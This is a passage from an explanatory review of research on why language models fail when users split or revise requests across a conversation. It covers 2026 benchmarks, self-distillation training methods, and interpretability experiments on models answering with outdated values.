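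Part of this loss comes from the scoring, because one wrong switch fails the whole question. A model that resists each wrong suggestion 90% of the time will resist three in a row only 73% of the time. Guo and colleagues added a useful control, in which the suggestion after "none of the above" was the correct answer. Some models switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate. On a test containing only correct suggestions, those models would have seemed flexible when they were switching indiscriminately.

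### The newest models

Several benchmarks from October and November 2026 cover newer models, but none repeats Intent-Eval's comparison. The closest is a test of assistants that use websites. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynaRev*, had a simulated user revise the request partway through a task. (They are a different group from the one that described state momentum.) In their example, a user who asked for a daytime flight might add that it must be nonstop, or ask for an overnight flight instead. The scores are the average share of requirements that the assistant met:

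| October 2026 | Shorter tasks, requirement added | Shorter tasks, requirement replaced | Longer tasks, requirement added | Longer tasks, requirement replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.3% | 64.2% | 40.4% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.8% | 69.7% | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.5% | 75.9% | 60.6% | 64.7% |

On the shorter tasks, all three models did worse when the user replaced a requirement than when the user added one, but on the longer tasks they did better. The scores come from different groups of tasks, some with as few as 23, so differences between the tasks may explain these results. Intent-Eval avoids this problem by testing every task under every condition.

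Splitting a task across messages doesn't always hurt the newest models. *DailySafe* (November 2026) tests safety awareness in everyday conversations with images, and includes a control that combines all the user's messages into one. On its stricter score, combining the messages lowered GPT-6 Sol's result from 92.5% to 89.7%, left Claude Opus 5.5's at about 93% and raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 82.9% to 88.2%. The task is very different from mathematics or database queries, so these results don't show that newer models have overcome the problem Laban and colleagues found.

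Without a matched control, a decline during a conversation is hard to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (2026), also from November, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. *ToolTurns* warns that this drop doesn't isolate the effect of depending on earlier conversation, because the automatic judge did not receive the tool results from earlier requests and could not always identify the source of reused information.

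The user's wording also affects the newest models. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) tested coding assistants on the same 50 software faults with two kinds of simulated user. One always described the fault clearly and correctly identified its cause. The other varied as real developers do, and was sometimes vague or wrong. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were higher when the assistant fixed the fault in fewer turns. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.656 with the clear user and 0.580 with the varied one, while Claude Opus 5 fell only from 0.688 to 0.668. These users did not change their requests, but explicit templates may similarly raise some models' scores more than others'.

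## What retraining and internal measurements show about the cause

Comparing versions of a conversation shows when a language model fails, but not why. Suppose a chef's order changes from 4 bags of onions to 2 and the model still answers $300. The model may have lost the new number, or it may have kept it but used the old one anyway. To find the cause, researchers have retrained models on such conversations and measured what happens inside them as they answer.

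### Learning from the finished request

Chen and colleagues, who built the onion test, also propose a training method called Intent-OPSD. OPSD stands for on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is given an easier version of the task. The model in training, called the student, receives the full dialogue. The frozen copy, called the teacher, receives the whole task in one message that reflects the user's decision. The quantity in the teacher's message is 2 bags if the user accepted the change and 4 if the user rejected it.

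1. The student works through the conversation and writes a final answer.
2. At each word of that answer, the student and the teacher each assign a probability to every possible next word.
3. The training program adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

For an answer $y$, the program reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \text{JS}(p^S_t, p^T_t)$$

where $p^S_t$ and $p^T_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at word $t$, and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero when the two are identical. The four Intent-Eval conditions count equally. After training, the student answers from the dialogue alone.

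Chen and colleagues kept a training task only if the model could already solve both the original and the revised version in a single message. For Qwen3-8B, 451 of the 500 candidate mathematics tasks passed. Because the model could already solve these tasks, any improvement after training probably comes from learning to use that ability in a conversation, rather than from better arithmetic.

For comparison, they gave the same models ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks and dialogues, with the teacher's correct answers as the text to reproduce. These are the average accuracies of four models on tool calls, code, databases and mathematics:

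| Condition | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.10% | 55.57% | 59.42% |
| Neutral questions | 42.71% | 51.83% | 55.55% |
| Accepted change | 40.96% | 43.03% | 50.93% |
| Rejected change | 31.46% | 39.13% | 38.57% |
| Average | 40.31% | 47.39% | 51.12% |

Intent-OPSD raised accuracy by 10.81 points on average, compared with 7.08 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its largest gain, 13.3 points, came in conversations where the task arrived in pieces and nobody suggested a change. The gain was 10.0 points after an accepted change and 7.1 after a rejected one. The accuracy gap between conversations with no suggested change and those with a rejected one therefore grew from 14.6 points to 20.9. The training mostly helped models handle a task that arrives in pieces, and helped less with suggested changes.

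Qwen3-8B got worse at some of the cases Intent-OPSD targeted. On mathematics problems where the user rejected a change, its accuracy fell from 37.86% to 23.30% (from 39 correct answers out of 103 to 24). Ordinary fine-tuning caused a smaller drop, to 28.16%. When the user accepted the change, accuracy rose from 54.37% to 64.08% with Intent-OPSD. The model may have become more likely to use a suggested number whether or not the user accepted it. A lack of examples can't explain the drop, since a quarter of the training conversations contained a rejected change. However, this was a single training run, and the other three models improved on the same kind of case.

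Longer conversations give a better idea of what the models learned. The training conversations contained at most one suggested change, but Chen and colleagues also tested the models on up to four rejected suggestions in a row:

| Rejected suggestions | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.58% | 55.98% | 60.62% |
| One | 32.19% | 40.32% | 38.84% |
| Four | 26.81% | 38.58% | 35.22% |

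The models trained with Intent-OPSD lost 25 points after four rejections, more than the untrained models did. If they had learned the general rule that a rejected suggestion doesn't count, repeated rejections should have done little harm.

The training and test tasks were different, but the changes had the same format. Chen and colleagues added the benchmark's own messages to the training conversations, so in both phases the user proposes a replacement, asks what the model thinks of it, and then accepts or rejects it. The shared phrase in Kim and colleagues' templates creates much the same problem. Chen and colleagues' results don't show whether the training would help with a user who writes "actually, two bags", or who changes two things at once. Using the method on real conversations would also require a reliable way to work out the final request, which the benchmark supplies.

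### Training on conversations without changes of mind

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, had already used a similar method on tasks that arrive in pieces. (Tianlang Chen led this work, and Junle Chen led Intent-Eval.) Their simulated users never change their minds. They first fine-tuned each model to wait or ask when a detail was missing. They then trained its final answers against those of a frozen copy that received all the pieces in one message. These are the results on school mathematics:

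| Model | One message, before training | Across turns, before | Across turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

The trained models reached between 92% and 100% of their original one-message scores. Training lowered the smallest model's score by 7.6 points when all the pieces came in one message, and changed the others' scores by at most 4.4 points. The fine-tuning stage alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to only 55.6%, so learning to wait for missing details was not enough.

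Chen, Wu and Leskovec then trained the mathematics-trained models further on 45 to 67 examples of tool calls or 96 to 201 database queries. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 45.0% to 84.9% on tool calls and from 31.4% to 62.0% on databases, close to its one-message scores. These training sets are as small as those Liu, Schwartz and Smith used for inoculation, and by the same reasoning they suggest that the models already had most of the ability. But the extra examples also taught the strict output format. Phi-4 improved from 29.9% to 89.0% on tool calls, far above its original one-message score of 67.3%, so part of the gain did not come from following a conversation better.

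In a preliminary test, the simulated user gave some false values and corrected them later. The trained version of Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as it had on the same problems with an ordinary user. If this result holds up, a model can learn to handle corrections even when its training conversations contain none. We would expect this from Min and colleagues' missed-connection explanation, which is that a model can have the information without using it.

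*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the model's own earlier replies. Its teacher receives the user's messages with those replies removed, and for the final answer it also receives the complete task. Across tool calls, code, databases and mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on split tasks rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its one-message average barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 53.0%. The 66.1% average comes from separate versions, each trained on one kind of task. A single version trained on a mixture of all four reached 68.3%. Neither result shows whether the improvement transfers to kinds of task not seen in training.

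Zheng and colleagues also ran a test without any retraining, which gives more direct evidence about the cause. They took the base model's conversations, deleted all its earlier replies, and had it answer the final message again:

| Task | Earlier replies kept | Earlier replies deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.75% | 54.45% |
| Mathematics | 60.20% | 78.01% |
| Databases | 38.18% | 43.22% |
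| Code | 74.39% | 79.88% |

The user's messages were the same in both columns, so the model's own replies must have caused some of the failures. The size of the effect depends on the model and the method, since Li and colleagues saw a much smaller improvement when they replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged".

### Old values that win

None of this shows what happens to a value after the user replaces it. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that tested models on medical questions) studied old-value errors directly and called them "stale binding". In its simplest test, a program repeatedly assigns a new number to one variable, with unrelated lines in between, and the model must give the latest number. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable never changed. With eight old values, its accuracy was 51% on 20-line lists and 38% on 80-line lists. Of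 its 333 wrong answers across the whole test, 331 were old values of the right variable.

Larger models can handle more updates. GPT-4o and two models with about 70 billion parameters still made mistakes with 64 old values, although they answered correctly on every list of the same length that contained no updates. In a harder test with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 conversations, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned at greater length, answered correctly in all 36.

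Guo and colleagues explain the errors with a simplified model of attention, in which the current and old values compete for a fixed total weight. Suppose the current value's attention score is higher than that of each of the $k$ old values by a margin $\Delta$. Its share of the weight is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + k e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a margin of 2, the current value gets 88% of the weight against one old value, 48% against eight and 10% against 64. The current value's score stays the same, but eight or more old values together outweigh it.

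### Reading the current value from inside

To test whether models lose the current value, Guo and colleagues generated 1,200 dialogues in which users update their preferences for meals, music and learning styles. In one, the user's preferred learning style changes from visual to reading, but Qwen2.5-7B later answers "visual".

They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. Just before the model answers, its final layer contains a long list of numbers, $h$. The probe turns that list into a probability for each of the 21 values in the dialogues:

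$$q(v \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)_v$$

Guo and colleagues fitted the probe's $W$ and $b$ on some dialogues and tested it on others. When the model wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. With shuffled labels, the figure was between 3% and 6%, so the probe wasn't succeeding by chance. The model's internal state still encoded the current value, although the model might not have been using it.

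Attention offers a possible reason. For each attention head (one of the many small units that assign these weights), let $A_{\text{old}}$ be the weight on old values and $A_{\text{current}}$ the weight on the current one. The old-value share is

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

An attention head that puts 0.3 of its weight on old values and 0.1 on the current one has an old-value share of 75%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average share was 19.4 points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values in all five models with a reliable comparison, but this also happened when they answered correctly, so the shift alone doesn't produce an error.

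### Replacing parts of a failed run

To test whether the correlation between attention and errors is causal, Guo and colleagues took 120 of the number lists that Qwen2.5-7B had failed. They made a second version of each by renaming the variable in the earlier lines, so that the old numbers belonged to a different variable, and the model got these versions right. They then reran the failed lists, each time replacing one part of the model's internal activity with the same part from the successful run.

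They measured the effect with the gap $g$ between the model's scores for the current answer and the old one:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{replaced}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

If the gap is −2 in the failed run, 3 in the successful one and 1 after the replacement, then $R$ is 60, which means the replacement restored 60% of the difference. Replacing activity in the late layers restored 78.1% on average, and replacing it in the early and middle layers had almost no effect. Replacing the old values' keys, the numbers that attention matches against the question, restored 49.2%. These results are good evidence that competition from old values causes errors in Qwen2.5-7B, at least on number lists.

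In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, Guo and colleagues removed the attention heads that most favoured old values. This corrected 38.4% of the errors in held-out examples, compared with 8.7% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The findings cover different models:

| Finding | Models |
|---|---|
| The current value is still readable during old-value errors | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia-160M |
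| The old-value share is clearly higher in errors than in correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B, but not Llama 3.1 8B |
| Updates shift attention towards old values, even in correct answers | five models with up to 8 billion parameters |
| Replacing or removing specific parts changes the answer | Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-160M |

The preference dialogues have a flaw that affects the probe and attention results. In half of them, the user later writes "I am still thinking about" the old value. Guo and colleagues count this as a passing mention, but a reader could think the user has returned to the earlier choice. By their counts, 507 of Qwen2.5-7B's 589 old-value answers came from these dialogues. When they changed the message to make clear the value was out of date, the model's accuracy on this half rose from 12.3% to 62.5%.

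Many of the apparent old-value errors were therefore reasonable readings of ambiguous user messages. But some were real errors, since the model still gave an old value in 25.5% of the reworded dialogues. Moving a clearly outdated mention closer to the question also raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old-value answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave none in either position. The number lists contain no such mentions, so the replacement results don't have this problem.

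### Repair without retraining

If attention to old values causes the errors, redirecting it to the current value should correct them. Guo and colleagues used a program to find the current and old values in each preference dialogue. In selected heads, they raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones, without changing the model's weights. For comparison, they left the attention scores unchanged and added a reminder of the current value just before the question.

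| Model | Unaltered | Attention redirected | Reminder added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

Nearly all the answers that were right before the adjustment stayed right. Redirecting attention to random positions had almost no effect. The adjustment corrected only 13 of Qwen2.5-14B's 491 old-value errors. That may be a limit of the method, because the last two models in the table received a fixed adjustment, while the others received one tailored to each dialogue.

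This isn't yet a practical repair, because a program that can find the current value could give the answer itself. It is also limited evidence about the cause, because pushing a model hard enough towards the right value could correct an error that began somewhere else. Guo and colleagues don't claim to have found a single cause shared by all the models.

### Long logs and stronger models

Outsiders can't make these measurements on the strongest commercial models, so Guo and colleagues had to rely on the models' answers. They wrote logs of a warehouse or a software release system with 16 slots, each holding one item. Each line describes a move of items between two, three or four slots, but some moves have no effect because they were cancelled or were only trials. After 2,048 lines, the model has to name the item in one slot.

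GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space on another nine. Both got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots, so they understood the question.

This comparison doesn't show that they preferred old values, though, because with the list of final contents they no longer had to follow the moves. In one failed log, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly traced an item backwards through 210 moves before making a mistake. At that rate, a full trace takes roughly 280 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.7% of the time would finish a trace of that length correctly only about 43% of the time.

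All 13 of Claude Opus 4.8's completed wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. But 16 items changed places hundreds of times, so nearly every item will have been in every slot at some point, and almost any wrong answer would fit this pattern. The model is at least as likely to have made a slip in a long calculation as to have failed to choose the latest value.

### Misreading the user

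*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), places the fault earlier, in how the model interprets the user. (They are not the group behind inoculation.) They separate working out what the user wants, $I$, from producing the response, $R$, given the conversation so far, $C$:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% when a task came in one message and 48.5% when it came in pieces. If the model scores 92.7% on the split requests it understands and fails all the others, it understood about 52% of them.

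Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a second language model, a mediator, that rewrites the conversation as one clear request before the assistant acts on it. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. A memory tool that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%. They conclude that the models remembered the facts but failed to work out how the user meant them to apply. That agrees with the probe results, in which the current value was present but the models didn't use it.

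They also argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, because users leave out information that no model can recover. This doesn't fit their own test, where every necessary detail has arrived by the last message and the mediator works from the same conversation with only a few general rules. Chen, Wu and Leskovec also closed at least three quarters of the gap on mathematics through training. One of the mediator's rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, so it may succeed partly for the same reason that deleting those replies helped in Zheng and colleagues' test.

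Misreadings cause some failures. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. Every later suggestion is then wrong, however well the assistant handles the rest of the conversation. Their system, Loci, keeps a separate record of how the assistant interpreted each exchange. When the user rejects a suggestion, Loci estimates the probability that each interpretation ruled out what the user wanted, then removes or checks the most doubtful ones. In free-form conversations in four domains, it reached the right answer with 46% to 79% fewer additional exchanges than the best alternative. The assistant's task was to narrow down a list of candidates, so the results don't show how often misreadings cause failures in other kinds of task.

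Old-value errors can also develop after a model has processed the update correctly, at least in the small model Pythia-160M. Guo and colleagues followed 121 old-value errors in that model. In 39 of them, the model favoured the old value straight after the update, and in the other 82 it did so only after more text. Correcting the key of the updated value prevented 93% of the errors when the question came immediately, but only 9% when it came after the rest of the conversation.

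### A selection fault can still come from training

Even when the right value is available and the model answers with a different one, the training data may be at fault, because training determines which earlier words the model attends to. If the latest value seldom mattered in the training text, the model may have learned only a slight preference for it. The probe and the replacement tests show where in the model the error arises, but not how the model came to work that way.

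The retraining results suggest that the design can perform better. Chen, Wu and Leskovec left all the original weights unchanged and trained only a small add-on, yet the models recovered most of the performance they had lost on split tasks. Kim and colleagues drew the same inference about their trackers, but here there is better evidence that the ability was already present. The inference is weaker for rejected changes, where Intent-OPSD helped least.

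The design still makes these errors possible. Old values stay in the conversation and can take attention from the latest one. Guo and colleagues prove that rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, doesn't guarantee the latest value a higher score than older ones. A booking record doesn't have this problem once the tracker has updated it, because writing 15:00 into a slot removes 11:45.

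Researchers could learn more by combining the two approaches. They could measure a model's old-value share, train the model on changes of mind, and then measure the share again on changes worded in unfamiliar ways. If the share fell and the answers improved, the earlier training would be the likelier cause. If the answers improved only with familiar wording, the model would probably have learned the format of the training examples.

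Training can be at fault even when the data contains enough examples. Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that models guess too early because developers train them to give a helpful answer straight away, and Chen, Wu and Leskovec offer a similar explanation. If a developer added thousands of conversations in which users change their minds but still rewarded an immediate answer to every message, the model would still learn to guess before it had all the details.
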